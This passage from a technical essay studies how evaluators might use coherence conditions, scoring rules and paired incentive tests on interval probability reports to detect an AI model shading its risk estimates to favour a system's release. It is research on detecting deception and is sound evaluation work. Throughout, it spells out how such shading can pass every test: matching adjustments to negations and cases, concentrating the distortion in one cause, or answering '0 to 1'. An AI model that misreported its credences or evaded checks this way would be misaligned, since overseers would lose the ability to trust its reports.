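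If the model shades A down by 0.05, it reports 0.25 to 0.35. With not-A unchanged, the two sums that conjugacy requires to equal 1 both fall to 0.95, so conjugacy fails by 0.05. There is still no sure loss, because the upper probabilities add up to 1.05, which is above 1, and the lower ones to 0.85, which is below 1.

If the system shades its interval for A down by 0.15, it reports 0.15 to 0.25. The upper probabilities then add up to 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95, which is a sure loss of 0.05.

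In general, shading the interval for A produces a sure loss only if the shift is larger than the interval's width. Honest intervals for A and not-A have the same width, w, because conjugacy makes each the mirror image of the other, so their upper probabilities add up to 1 + w. Shading A down by d reduces this sum to 1 + w − d, which is below 1 only if d is greater than w, and the sure loss is then d − w. The same rule holds for shading A up, where the sure loss arises because the lower probabilities add up to more than 1.

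Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, express such losses as a rate of profit. If the upper probabilities of a complete list of cases add up to s, and s is less than 1, a bettor can guarantee a profit of (1 − s)/s on the money put in. Here that is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. Neither figure reliably shows how much the model shaded its answer, because the first 0.10 of the shift produced no loss.

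Equivalently, a sure loss arises only when the reported interval for A lies entirely outside the honest one. A model can therefore greatly understate a rare danger without incurring a sure loss. If its honest interval is 0.02 to 0.10, it can report 0 to 0.02, which cuts its upper probability to a fifth, and avoid sure loss because the two intervals touch at 0.02. Conjugacy fails by 0.08 at the upper end and 0.02 at the lower end.

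A model can also adjust its second answer to offset only part of the change in the first. If it lowers A by 0.15 and raises not-A by 0.10, the conditions respond only to the mismatch of 0.05. If it raises not-A by the full 0.15, it reports 0.15 to 0.25 for A and 0.75 to 0.85 for not-A, which satisfies every condition.

### Widening an interval

Suppose the model widens A to 0.30–0.90 and leaves not-A at 0.60–0.70. The upper probability of A and the lower probability of not-A now sum to 1.50, so conjugacy fails by 0.50 at that end. At the other end, 0.30 + 0.70 is still 1. A shift moves both sums by the same amount, while widening raises the first sum, lowers the second, or does both. Comparing the two sums therefore gives some indication of whether the model shifted or widened the interval.

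Quaeghebeur, in *Characterizing coherence, correcting incoherence*, pictures the sets of buying prices that avoid sure loss as a region with no lower boundary. Widening an interval only lowers those prices, so it cannot create a sure loss.

Natural extension completely undoes the widening in this example. The answer for not-A implies that A lies between 0.30 and 0.40. This range is inside the reported one, so the natural extension for A is the honest interval. A shift is harder to undo. If the model reports 0.25 to 0.35 for A, the natural extension is 0.30 to 0.35, which corrects the lower end but keeps the false upper end.

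Natural extension can't be applied to answers that produce a sure loss, because no distribution fits them. Quaeghebeur proposes lowering the buying prices until they are coherent, and treats this as an optimisation with several goals, which can have many equally good solutions. With A at 0.15–0.25 and not-A at 0.60–0.70, changing the prices as little as possible can leave A with any exact probability from 0.25 to 0.30. The answers certainly contradict each other, but the arithmetic doesn't identify which one the model distorted.

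### An event and its separate cases

Now suppose the honest interval for failure is 0.35 to 0.45, and failure has four possible causes that exclude each other, each with an honest interval of 0.08 to 0.12. These five intervals are coherent. If the model lowers each cause's interval by 0.04 and leaves the interval for failure unchanged, the upper probabilities of the causes add up to 4 × 0.08 = 0.32. The model would then sell tickets on all four causes for a total of 0.32 and still pay 0.35 for a ticket on failure, so it has a sure loss of 0.03.

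For the general threshold, let there be k cases of width w and a whole of width W, and let the centres of the case intervals add up to c, the centre of the whole. Shading every case down by d leaves upper probabilities that add up to c + kw/2 − kd. The lower probability of the whole is c − W/2. There is a sure loss if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which means

d > w/2 + W/(2k).

In the example, the threshold is 0.02 + 0.0125 = 0.0325. The shading of 0.04 exceeds this by 0.0075 on each of the four causes, which gives the loss of 0.03.

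Subadditivity detects much smaller distortions. It requires the causes' upper probabilities to add up to at least 0.45, the upper probability of failure. The honest ones add up to 0.48, so the model can lower them by a total of 0.03 without violating the condition. Subadditivity therefore fails only when d is greater than w/2 − W/(2k), or 0.0075, whereas conjugacy detects smaller distortions too. Subadditivity would do the same only if the honest interval for failure were as wide as the four causes' intervals combined.

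Dividing failure into more causes lowers the threshold for each cause, but only up to a point. In the table, the intervals stay 0.04 wide for each cause and 0.10 wide for failure.

| Number of causes | Shading per cause needed for a sure loss | Total shading needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 0.045 | More than 0.09 |
| 4 | More than 0.0325 | More than 0.13 |
| 8 | More than 0.0263 | More than 0.21 |

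The threshold per cause always includes half the width of that cause's own interval, so the model can shade each cause by 0.02 without a sure loss, however many causes there are. The width of the interval for failure also adds to the threshold, but it adds less per cause as the number of causes grows.

The total in the last column rises because every extra interval adds slack. Adding causes therefore makes detection easier if the model takes a fixed amount off each answer, but harder if it spreads a fixed total across them. If the intervals narrowed in proportion, so that eight causes had widths of 0.02, the total threshold would stay at 0.13. The intervals may not narrow this way in practice, because Li and colleagues cite a benchmark whose creators noted that models' stated probabilities tend to cluster on round values.

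The sure-loss test can miss a distortion concentrated in one cause. If the model reports that one cause is impossible and answers honestly about the other three, the upper probabilities sum to 0.36, which is still above 0.35. Subadditivity fails by 0.09, but no bettor can guarantee a profit, even though the model has denied a danger it gives a probability of about 10%.

Asking about groups of causes closes part of this gap. Suppose the two causes that involve misuse have an honest combined interval of 0.17 to 0.23. If the model denies one of them, the upper probabilities for the two causes add up to 0.12, which is 0.05 below the lower probability for misuse, so the intervals incur a sure loss. The questions then form a tree like those of Moral and colleagues.

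Widening is also harder to undo when the model is asked about several cases than when it is asked about a claim and its negation. If the model widens its interval for one cause to 0.08–0.60, its other answers imply an upper bound of 0.45 − 3 × 0.08 = 0.21. Natural extension therefore removes most of the widening but doesn't restore the honest upper bound of 0.12.

### Distortions that pass every dual question

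A model might apply one rule to all its answers, including those about negations. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) studies rules that turn an ordinary probability P into an interval. With one set of values in the paper, the lower probability is 1.25P − 0.15 and the upper probability is 1.25P − 0.10, both clipped to the range 0 to 1. The paper uses the rule to describe people with conflicting attitudes to risk, but the rule would also suit a model that plays down rare dangers.

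The rule gives an event with a probability of 0.08 an interval with both ends at 0, and gives its negation an interval with both ends at 1. Conjugacy holds for this and every other dual pair, so dual questions would never reveal the distortion. But if a failure has exactly three possible causes, which are mutually exclusive and have a probability of 0.08 each, the failure has a probability of 0.24, and the rule gives it an interval of 0.15 to 0.20. The model would then pay 0.15 for a ticket on the failure and give away tickets on all three causes, for a sure loss of 0.15.

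Pulling every answer towards the middle has a similar result. If the lower probability is 0.6P + 0.1 and the upper probability is 0.6P + 0.3, conjugacy again holds for every event. Superadditivity fails by 0.10 for any two exclusive events that don't cover every possibility, because the sum of their lower probabilities includes the extra 0.1 twice, while the lower probability of "either" includes it once. The paper proves that rules of this form give coherent intervals only when there are just two possible outcomes. So partitioned questions are worth asking even when a model passes every dual test.

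The next table shows which conditions fail under each distortion. Coherence fails whenever any other condition fails. In the rows about causes, the evaluator has not asked about negations.

| Distortion | Conjugacy | Superadditivity and subadditivity | Avoiding sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A down by 0.05, not-A unchanged | Fails by 0.05 | Pass | Pass |
| A down by 0.15, not-A unchanged | Fails by 0.15 | Subadditivity fails by 0.05 | Loss of 0.05 |
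| A widened to 0.30–0.90, not-A unchanged | Fails by 0.50 at one end | Pass | Pass |
| A down and not-A up by the same amount | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Four causes down by 0.02 each, failure unchanged | Not tested | Subadditivity fails by 0.05 | Pass |
| Four causes down by 0.04 each, failure unchanged | Not tested | Subadditivity fails by 0.13 | Loss of 0.03 |
| One of four causes denied, failure unchanged | Not tested | Subadditivity fails by 0.09 | Pass |
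| Four causes down by 0.04 each, failure down by 0.16 | Not tested | Pass | Pass |
| All answers stretched towards 0 and 1, with three causes at 0.08 | Pass | Subadditivity fails by 0.20 | Loss of 0.15 |

In two rows, the model changes all its answers to match, and these answers pass every condition the evaluator can test. A later section discusses what that means for honesty.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

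Real answers also contain errors unrelated to shading, and these errors most easily trigger the most sensitive condition. Suppose the honest intervals are again 0.30–0.40 and 0.60–0.70, and each endpoint has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. Almost every honest pair would then violate conjugacy at least slightly, so the evaluator needs a tolerance. The table gives the share of pairs that each test would flag. The conjugacy test uses the upper probability of A and the lower probability of not-A.

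| Test | Honest answers | A shaded down by 0.05 | A shaded down by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugacy sum wrong by more than 0.05 | 24% | 51% | 99% |
| Sure loss | 2% | 12% | 88% |

Sure loss produces few false alarms, but it misses most small distortions. The two tests are more alike than they look, because

u(A) + u(not A) − 1 = [u(A) + l(not A) − 1] + width of not-A.

The bracketed term is the conjugacy violation, so when the model understates A, a sure loss appears only if the violation exceeds the width. In this example, a conjugacy test with a tolerance of 0.10 would give the same percentages as the sure-loss test.

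With sure loss, the model being tested sets the tolerance through the width of its intervals, and a vacuous interval removes the test entirely. An evaluator who measures the random error can instead choose a tolerance that doesn't depend on those widths.

Evidence from people suggests that honest violations of conjugacy can be large. *Never Say “Not”* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed an experiment in which 223 participants read sentences from a climate report and gave lower, best and upper estimates of the probability the report's authors had in mind. Two of the sentences were duals, one calling it "very likely" that heat waves and similar extremes would become more frequent and the other "very unlikely" that they would not.

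The lower estimates added up to less than 1 for 83.4% of participants, and the upper estimates to more than 1 for 97.8%, so at most about 19% had a sure loss. Conjugacy held roughly on average, with mean sums of 1.05 and 1.08, but individual answers varied widely. Between 14% and 48% of participants were more than 0.2 away from 1, depending on the experimental condition and the sum used, including the sum of the two best estimates. The variation might be smaller for people's own credences about clearly worded events, because these participants were interpreting someone else's words and the double negative in the second sentence may have confused them.

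Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, studied single probabilities from three small open language models in simulations of how opinions spread. Each simulated agent sees its own earlier probability and those of its neighbours, then gives a new one. Imel and Qi described the same situation once for a claim and once for its complement, subtracting each probability from 1 in the second version. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, Qwen3-4B's two answers added up to about 1.19 on average, and the typical pair's sum was 0.33 above or below 1.

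Repeating the questions and averaging the answers removes only part of this error. Imel and Qi distinguish how far a model's averaged answers violate a condition from how far its single answers do on average. If a model answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random to both questions, its averages are consistent, but single pairs are off by 0.3 on average. With 80 samples per question, Llama-3.2-3B's averages were off by 0.168, compared with 0.184 for single answers. Most of its inconsistency was therefore systematic, and more samples would not have removed it.

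Averaging helps a great deal when errors vary between runs. Nine independent repeats would reduce the standard deviation of each endpoint in the earlier example from 0.03 to 0.01. A conjugacy test with a tolerance of 0.03 would then flag about 3% of honest pairs and 92% of pairs with A shaded by 0.05. Averaging would help much less with models that give nearly the same answer every time, as GPT-OSS-120B did for Andrews and Sarkar.

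A systematic error can also cancel out shading. If a model's paired answers tend to add up to 1.19, lowering one of them by 0.19 makes the pair look consistent. The lean towards "yes" that Li and colleagues found in Jev brought the total for a partition into three exclusive labels to about 1.14. A model with that bias could understate the three probabilities by 0.14 in total and appear more coherent than when it was honest.

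The choice of tolerance can change which system looks more consistent. In Li and colleagues' data, Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation were off by more than 0.1 in 19.0% of pairs, compared with 11.9% for the stated probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B. But Qwen's violations were much larger when they occurred, so its average violation was about twice Jev's. An evaluator should report the average size of the violations as well as the share above the tolerance.

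### A paired test with and without an incentive

Because of these biases, an evaluator has to compare a violation with the same model's behaviour when it has no reason to shade its estimates. The evaluator could ask every dual and partitioned question in two versions. In the incentive version, the evaluator gives the model a goal that depends on the system's release and tells it that a high risk estimate will delay the release. The neutral version has a passage of similar length that gives the model no reason to prefer a high or low estimate.

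The neutral passage controls for irrelevant context. Andrews and Sarkar's results show why this is needed, since even a remark that the person asking had invested about 10% of their savings in the company made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. The two versions also need to contain the same evidence about the system. In Imel and Qi's simulations, Qwen's paired answers added up to about 1.18 without the text of a source and about 0.89 with it, so the extra information reversed the direction of the violation.

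A third version could reverse the incentive, so that a high estimate of failure serves the model's goal. If the model is shading its estimates, they should fall when the incentive favors low ones and rise when it favors high ones, a reversal there is no reason to expect if the extra text merely disturbs the model.

The evaluator asks each question several times in fresh sessions, averages the lower and upper probabilities separately, and calculates the two conjugacy sums. The average of the two sums, minus 1, is the pair's signed violation, which is negative when the answers add up to too little. The sign is essential because a violation can shrink even as the answers move in the direction shading would produce. If a pair's violation is +0.06 in the neutral version and −0.02 in the incentive version, it is smaller in the incentive version, but the answers have moved by 0.08 in that direction.

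The evaluator can also use the neutral answers to set the tolerance. For example, the evaluator can find the range that contains 95% of the neutral violations on half of the questions, then count how many pairs in each version fall outside that range on the other half. Using separate questions avoids fitting the tolerance to the data being tested. The procedure also works for partitions, with the gap between the whole and the sum of its cases in place of the conjugacy sums.

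To test whether the average change could be due to chance, the evaluator can adapt a method that Li and colleagues used to compare two systems, Jev and Qwen. For each pair of questions, the evaluator subtracts the neutral violation from the incentive violation. If the incentive has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a program can flip the signs at random 10,000 times and count how often the average is at least as large as the one observed. In Li and colleagues' comparison, none of the 10,000 random versions produced a difference as large as the real one.

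Such a test can detect shading too small to see in any single pair. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the incentive changes the average violation by 0.05, about 32 independent pairs give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. The result would apply to the model's behaviour across the set of questions and would not identify which answers were distorted.

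With both versions available, the evaluator can also compare the answers for A directly, which reveals a shift even if the model has adjusted not-A to match. The experiment can therefore validate the coherence conditions by measuring what proportion of these shifts also produce a violation among the incentive answers alone. That proportion matters for real risk estimates, where the model may know what depends on its answer and no neutral version may exist. If models usually adjust the negation and the separate cases too, the proportion will be close to zero however carefully the evaluator sets the tolerance.

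## Wide intervals and the problem of rewarding honest width

A model that is hiding its view does not have to adjust dozens of related answers to match. It can answer "0 to 1" to every open question, meaning every question that logic alone does not settle. Its credal set then contains every probability distribution, and its answers satisfy all five conditions:

- **Avoiding sure loss:** every distribution fits the answers.
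- **Conjugacy:** the upper probability of an event is 1 and the lower probability of its negation is 0, so they add up to 1.
- **Superadditivity:** the lower probabilities of two exclusive events add up to 0, and no event has a lower probability below that.
- **Subadditivity:** their upper probabilities add up to 2, which is more than any event can have.
- **Coherence:** one distribution makes the event impossible and another makes it certain, so both endpoints are attained.

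A less extreme widening can also satisfy conjugacy. The model in the first section held 0.20 to 0.30 for dangerous failure but reported 0.01 to 0.80. It can satisfy conjugacy by also reporting 0.20 to 0.99 for no such failure.

A check on coherence alone favours vagueness. If an evaluator ranked models by how often they violated the conditions, a model that always answered "0 to 1" would come first, ahead of an honest, well-informed model whose endpoints contained small random errors. The weakness comes from the betting scheme: Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, note that a bookmaker who knows the opponent can announce a lower buying price or a higher selling price than the bookmaker would really accept, and remain coherent.

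### Honest ignorance and evasive width

A wide interval is sometimes the honest answer. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) gives the example of someone who knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Many defenders of interval credences think this person should hold exactly that interval. Now suppose a second person has seen the coin land heads in 700 of 1,000 tosses, but also reports 0.05 to 0.95 to hide that heads is the better bet. The two reports are identical, although only the second is evasive.

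A check that uses only the reported intervals must give both people the same result. More questions about the coin would not help, because the second person can answer each one as the first would. An evaluator needs other information to tell them apart, such as the outcomes, the reporter's other behaviour or the evidence the reporter has seen.

Even knowing the evidence may not settle how wide the interval should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the amount of evidence from how specific it is and whether it conflicts. A model that has read a thousand pages of test results might honestly give a wide interval if half the results suggest that the system is safe and half suggest that it is not.

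### How outcomes reward honest single probabilities

Proper scoring rules reward honest reporting of a single probability once the outcome is known. De Finetti turned to them because betting can encourage misreporting. In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, a bookmaker has a credence of 0.50 in an event but expects the other player's credence to be 0.75. The bookmaker announces a price of 0.70, hoping to sell overpriced tickets, so the price doesn't reveal the bookmaker's credence.

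A scoring rule removes the opponent by giving the reporter a penalty that depends only on the report and the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if reporting the true credence always gives a lower expected penalty than any other report. The Brier score is strictly proper.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.20 that a system will fail, and reports r. Its penalty will be (1 − r)² if the system fails and r² if it doesn't, so its expected penalty is

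0.20(1 − r)² + 0.80r² = 0.16 + (r − 0.20)².

The last term is zero only when r = 0.20. The honest report has an expected penalty of 0.16, while a report of 0.05 has one of 0.1825. The model can't reduce its expected penalty by shading its report, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the model's credence to apply the rule. This works only if the model cares only about the penalty. A model with a strong interest in the system's release might accept an extra expected penalty of 0.0225.

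### Why no such rule exists for intervals

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) extends the definition to credal sets. Suppose a reporter's belief is a set P of probability distributions. A rule is proper if, under every distribution in P, reporting P has an expected penalty at least as low as any other report. It is strictly proper if reporting P also has a strictly lower expected penalty than each alternative under at least one distribution in P. Theorem 4.2 of the paper states that no strictly proper rule exists and a proper rule must give every report the same penalty.

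The argument compares two reporters. Let p be one of the distributions in P.

1. The first reporter believes P. Properness requires that, under p, reporting P costs no more than reporting p alone.
2. The second reporter believes exactly p. Properness requires that, under p, reporting p alone costs no more than reporting P.
3. The two reports therefore have the same expected penalty under p.

Now let P be the set of all distributions, which corresponds to the vacuous report. Since p can then be any distribution, the vacuous report ties with every honest precise one. If a model's credence is exactly 0.20, its expected penalty is the same whether it answers "0.20" or "0 to 1". Strict properness would require "0.20" to have the lower expected penalty, so no rule can be strictly proper.

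The rest of the theorem is easiest to see for a single event. The expected penalty of any fixed report is a straight line when plotted against the event's probability. The line for "0.20" meets the line for "0 to 1" at a probability of 0.20 and cannot fall below it anywhere else. If it did at 0.60, for example, a reporter with a credence of 0.60 would expect a lower penalty from saying "0.20" than from the honest answer "0.60", which has the same expected penalty as "0 to 1" at that probability.

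Two straight lines that meet at a point between 0 and 1 without crossing must be the same line. So "0.20" and "0 to 1" receive the same penalty if the system fails, and the same penalty if it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to every other report that leaves both outcomes possible. (A proper rule can still punish a reporter who calls an event impossible if the event then happens, because someone who honestly believes it impossible expects no such penalty.)

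### What the related results assume

Singh and colleagues do not assume continuity, but they use a strong definition that requires an honest report to do at least as well as the alternatives under every distribution in the set. Other writers reached similar conclusions from different assumptions.

Seidenfeld and colleagues (2012) assume that the penalty is a single number that changes continuously with the report, and that the scoring rule is strictly proper for single probabilities. They conclude that there are always two different intervals, one of which does at least as well as the other whether or not the event happens. The rule therefore gives a reporter who holds the other interval no reason to report it.

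Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, generalise this result to measures of accuracy, which need not involve payment. They also assume that inaccuracy is a number that depends only on the belief and the truth, and that rational believers regard only their own belief as rational. Dropping the assumption that the measure is continuous does little to avoid the result, because the measure would then have to be discontinuous almost everywhere.

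Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to drop the last assumption and let rational believers regard other beliefs as rational too. But under further plausible conditions, an interval must then get the same score as some single probability inside it. If that probability is the midpoint, "0.5" and "0 to 1" always score the same. They acknowledge that such a measure is useless to an experimenter who wants to elicit beliefs. In their view, this doesn't count against holding interval credences, because width reflects the quality of the evidence, not accuracy.

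Schoenfield assumes that accuracy scores for single probabilities run continuously from the worst possible to the best. Schoenfield also assumes that no coherent belief is dominated, meaning that no other belief is at least as accurate in every outcome and more accurate in one. If a coin lands heads, some single probability must get the same score as an interval credence of 0.05 to 0.95 for heads. If the two scored differently for tails, one would dominate the other, which the second assumption rules out. So they score the same however the coin lands, and accuracy alone can never require an interval credence.

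### Konek's alternative

In *IP Scoring Rules*, Konek (2019) rejects the assumption that no coherent belief may be dominated. Widening an interval makes it better at avoiding error but worse at pinning down the truth. A rule that strikes a particular balance between these aims should score some intervals worse than others whatever happens, so Konek thinks giving up on scoring rules for intervals is the "wrong moral" to draw from the impossibility results.

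Konek's penalty is a weighted average of two ordinary penalties, such as Brier scores. The penalty for the endpoint nearer the outcome has weight α, and the penalty for the farther endpoint has weight 1 − α. A higher α makes avoiding error more important. If α is 0.5 or less, only single probabilities are undominated. If α is 0.7, the undominated reports are exactly 0, exactly 1 and certain intervals, such as 0.1 to 0.377, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.845. Every interval is undominated for some value of α.

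The next table shows the penalties for three reports under four rules, where lower penalties are better. The first rule is the midpoint rule that Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler discuss, and the second and third rules come from Seidenfeld and colleagues.

| Penalty rule | "Exactly 0.5" | "0.3 to 0.7" | "0 to 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score of the endpoint nearer the outcome | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
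| The same score plus the width | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Konek's rule with α = 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Because these reports are symmetric around 0.5, each one carries the same penalty whether or not the event happens. The reporter therefore knows the penalty in advance, and the report with the lowest penalty is the same whatever the reporter believes. Under Konek's rule with α = 0.7, a completely ignorant reporter does better by claiming 0.3 to 0.7 than by reporting that ignorance.

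Konek proposes tailoring the elicitation rule to each reporter, and he points out that rules for single probabilities need tailoring too. Suppose someone has £3, values money logarithmically, and has credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in three outcomes. If the Brier penalty is in pounds, this person would report about 0.14, 0.24 and 0.62. But tailoring requires information about the reporter's attitudes, and a model that hides its credences could misreport its attitudes too.

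*Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* also finds that only some accuracy measures recommend imprecision, and only with some decision rules.

### Letting chance choose the decision rule

A reporter with an interval credence often can't rank two reports, because each does better than the other under some distributions in the credal set. Both of the following ways around the impossibility results settle this indecision.

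Seidenfeld and colleagues use a separate penalty for each endpoint. The penalty for the lower probability l is (1 − l)² if the event happens and 1 + l² if it doesn't. A reporter who judges every option by its worst case evaluates this penalty as if the event had its lowest credible probability, and so reports that probability. A similar penalty elicits the upper probability. Adding the two penalties breaks the method, because the total is then 1.5 for "exactly 0.5" and 2 for "0 to 1", whether or not the event happens. The reporter must instead minimize the first penalty and use the second only to break ties. A payment or a training reward is usually a single number, so it can't represent this ranking.

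Singh and colleagues add a user who makes a decision based on the report. The user announces how they will turn an interval into a decision, and the reporter receives a share of the resulting gain or loss. If the user always acts on the midpoint, a reporter whose interval is 0.4 to 0.6 can report exactly 0.5 and be no worse off. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, studied users who prepare for the worst case, but Singh and colleagues note that with such users an honest report only ties with others for best.

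Their solution is to tell the reporter in advance how likely each decision rule is, then draw the rule at random after the report. In a simple version, the user must choose an amount of protection between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 for failure and 0 for no failure, and the loss is the squared difference between the amount and the outcome, so the best amount equals the probability of failure. The user tosses a coin and acts on the reported lower probability if it lands heads and the upper probability if it lands tails.

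The reporter holds 0.4 to 0.6 and uses the same rule on its own belief, which means treating 0.4 as the probability of failure after heads and 0.6 after tails. The expected losses are:

| Report | Expected loss after heads | Expected loss after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 (honest) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Changing either endpoint increases the expected loss when the coin lands on one of its sides, so only the honest interval is best. Singh and colleagues' own version draws from all weighted averages of the endpoints, and they prove that the honest interval is still the only best report if every probability has its own best action.

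The proof depends on the reporter adopting the user's rule for its own belief. A reporter that treats 0.5 as the probability of failure however the coin lands would do best to report exactly 0.5. Singh and colleagues checked the rule with one simulated forecaster, so it remains open whether a language model would reason as the proof requires.

The method also needs outcomes, because the loss depends on what happens. An evaluator could use it to train or test a model on questions that get resolved, but not on questions such as whether a cancelled system would have failed. If a company does release a system, the outcome comes too late to inform the release decision.

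### Penalties for width

The simplest practical remedy is to penalize wide intervals. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, describes an example from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths in the United States. The Hub's interval score adds the width of the forecast interval to a multiple of how far the true value falls outside it. By November 2021, the Hub was combining the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and giving more weight to those with better records.

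For a 90% interval, the penalty is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If 250 people die, a forecast of 100 to 300 deaths gets a penalty of 200, a forecast of 100 to 200 gets 100 + 20 × 50 = 1,100, and a forecast of 0 to 10,000 gets 10,000. The overconfident second forecast and the evasive third one both get larger penalties than the first, which gives a reasonable range.

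The same score gives the wrong incentive for the probability of a single event, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and lies outside most honest intervals. With a multiple of 20, an interval of 0.05 to 0.20 has a penalty of 1.15 if the system does not fail and 16.15 if it does. The vacuous interval, 0 to 1, has a smaller penalty of 1 in both cases.

Without outcomes, the evaluator can penalize only an interval's width. Any single number then avoids the penalty, even if it misstates the model's credence. A model that honestly reports complete ignorance receives the full penalty on every question, while one that falsely reports exactly 0.02 receives none. Training a model with this penalty may therefore teach it to report precision it doesn't have.

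### Forced choices between bets

An evaluator can offer the model a choice between a ticket that pays out if the failure occurs and a ticket that pays out if a winning ball is drawn from an urn with a known proportion of winning balls. The evaluator can then vary the proportion to find where the model switches. If a model reports "0 to 1" but always switches at 0.25, it may hold a credence near 0.25.

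But an honestly ignorant model also has to choose, and it may adopt an arbitrary switching point that the evaluator mistakes for a hidden credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests distinguishing indecision from indifference by slightly improving one of the options. This settles the choice for someone who was indifferent, but someone who was undecided may remain so. To use this test, the evaluator would have to let the model answer "no preference".

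Choices for and against the same event can also reveal width. The encyclopedia describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse.

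Suppose a cautious model's credence in failure is the interval from 0.05 to 0.20. It might prefer an urn ticket with a 10% chance of winning to a ticket on failure, and an urn ticket with a 90% chance to a ticket on no failure. With a single credence, it could not strictly prefer the urn both times. An honestly ignorant model can therefore support its wide interval with these choices, but an evasive model can make the same ones. People may also avoid the uncertain bet because they suspect that whoever offers it knows more than they do, an explanation the encyclopedia attributes to Al-Najjar and Weinstein. A model could avoid an evaluator's bets for the same reason.

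### Stated width and later actions

A model's recommendations may imply a narrower interval than the one it states. Suppose it gives the probability of failure as "0 to 1" and then advises a company not to buy a $1 million backup, although a failure without one would cost $20 million. If the backup would prevent the whole loss, this advice minimises expected cost only when the probability of failure is at most 0.05.

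One such recommendation is consistent with the vacuous interval, because the interval contains probabilities that would justify the advice. But the recommendation conflicts with a policy of preparing for the worst case. Schoenfield points out that there is no agreed decision theory on which people with interval credences behave differently from people with precise ones, so the evaluator has to assume a decision rule before calling the advice inconsistent.

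A pattern of choices is more informative than a single choice. If the model recommends the backup whenever the break-even probability is below 0.04 and rejects it whenever that probability is higher, it is acting as if the risk were 0.04. However, an honestly ignorant model might have adopted that number as a working assumption to give consistent advice, and this check would count that sensible habit against it.

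### Width on comparable questions

The evaluator can also ask about past events whose outcomes are known. If a model gives 0.20 to 0.30 for each of a thousand such events, about 20% to 30% of them should have happened. Vacuous intervals pass this check automatically, so the evaluator must also look at the widths. If a model gives narrow, reliable intervals for earlier systems but "0 to 1" for the one its developer wants to release, the difference needs an explanation.

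A sudden vacuous answer about a new system may have a good explanation, because the system may be unlike any earlier one. Comparing it with the model's answers about earlier systems is fair only if the evidence about those systems was similarly thin, unspecific or conflicting. Otherwise an honest model would look evasive for recognising that it knows less. When researchers can check models' stated ranges, they usually find them too narrow. This makes a sudden vacuous answer more noticeable but doesn't show why the model gave it.

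For the closest comparison, the evaluator can ask the same question with and without an incentive to understate the risk, as in the paired test described earlier, and compare the intervals' widths as well as their endpoints. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, argue that moving from a precise credence to an imprecise one arbitrarily, without new evidence, is always irrational, although the reverse can be rational. An incentive isn't evidence about whether the system will fail, so an interval that widens when the incentive appears needs another explanation.

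A model with little information can easily pass this comparison honestly by giving the same wide interval both times. A model that answers "0 to 1" in both versions would also pass, no matter how much information it has.

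## What passing or failing a coherence test shows about honesty

A coherence test alone cannot establish that a model is lying or that its answers can be trusted. Failing the test, which means that no probability distribution fits the model's answers, gives more reason to suspect lying than passing gives to trust the answers.

### From contradiction to dishonesty

The argument from a failed test has three premises:

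1. Honest reports express one state of belief.
2. A rational state of belief is coherent.
3. These reports are incoherent.

The conclusion that the reports are not honest requires a fourth premise, that this model's beliefs are rational. Honesty is a match between reports and beliefs, so a reporter who accurately describes incoherent beliefs is honest. Without the fourth premise, the argument shows only that the reports do not express a single rational state of belief. That is still worth knowing, because a company should not base a release decision on contradictory figures, whatever caused the contradiction.

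Nobody can be perfectly coherent about everything. Dragonevskiy points out that checking full coherence across logically connected statements is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set. But checking groups of a fixed small size is fast. Computational difficulty can therefore excuse a capable model for a contradiction spread over hundreds of statements, but hardly for one between a question and its negation.

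### Noise around coherent beliefs

A model with coherent beliefs may still give incoherent reports. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and about combinations such as "rain and cold" and "rain or cold". They then added and subtracted the answers in eight ways that should each give zero. The results differed from zero in the same pattern as people's do, with larger errors when more probabilities were added than subtracted.

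To explain this, they use a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a coherent probability θ lies behind each answer. The reporter draws N samples from it, as if imagining N days and counting the rainy ones, then combines the count with a prior that pulls the answer towards 0.5. If β is the strength of the prior, the average report is

N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, the average report is 0.8θ + 0.1. The average reports for an event and its negation still add up to 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 1. But if four mutually exclusive cases cover every possibility, their average reports add up to 0.8 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.2.

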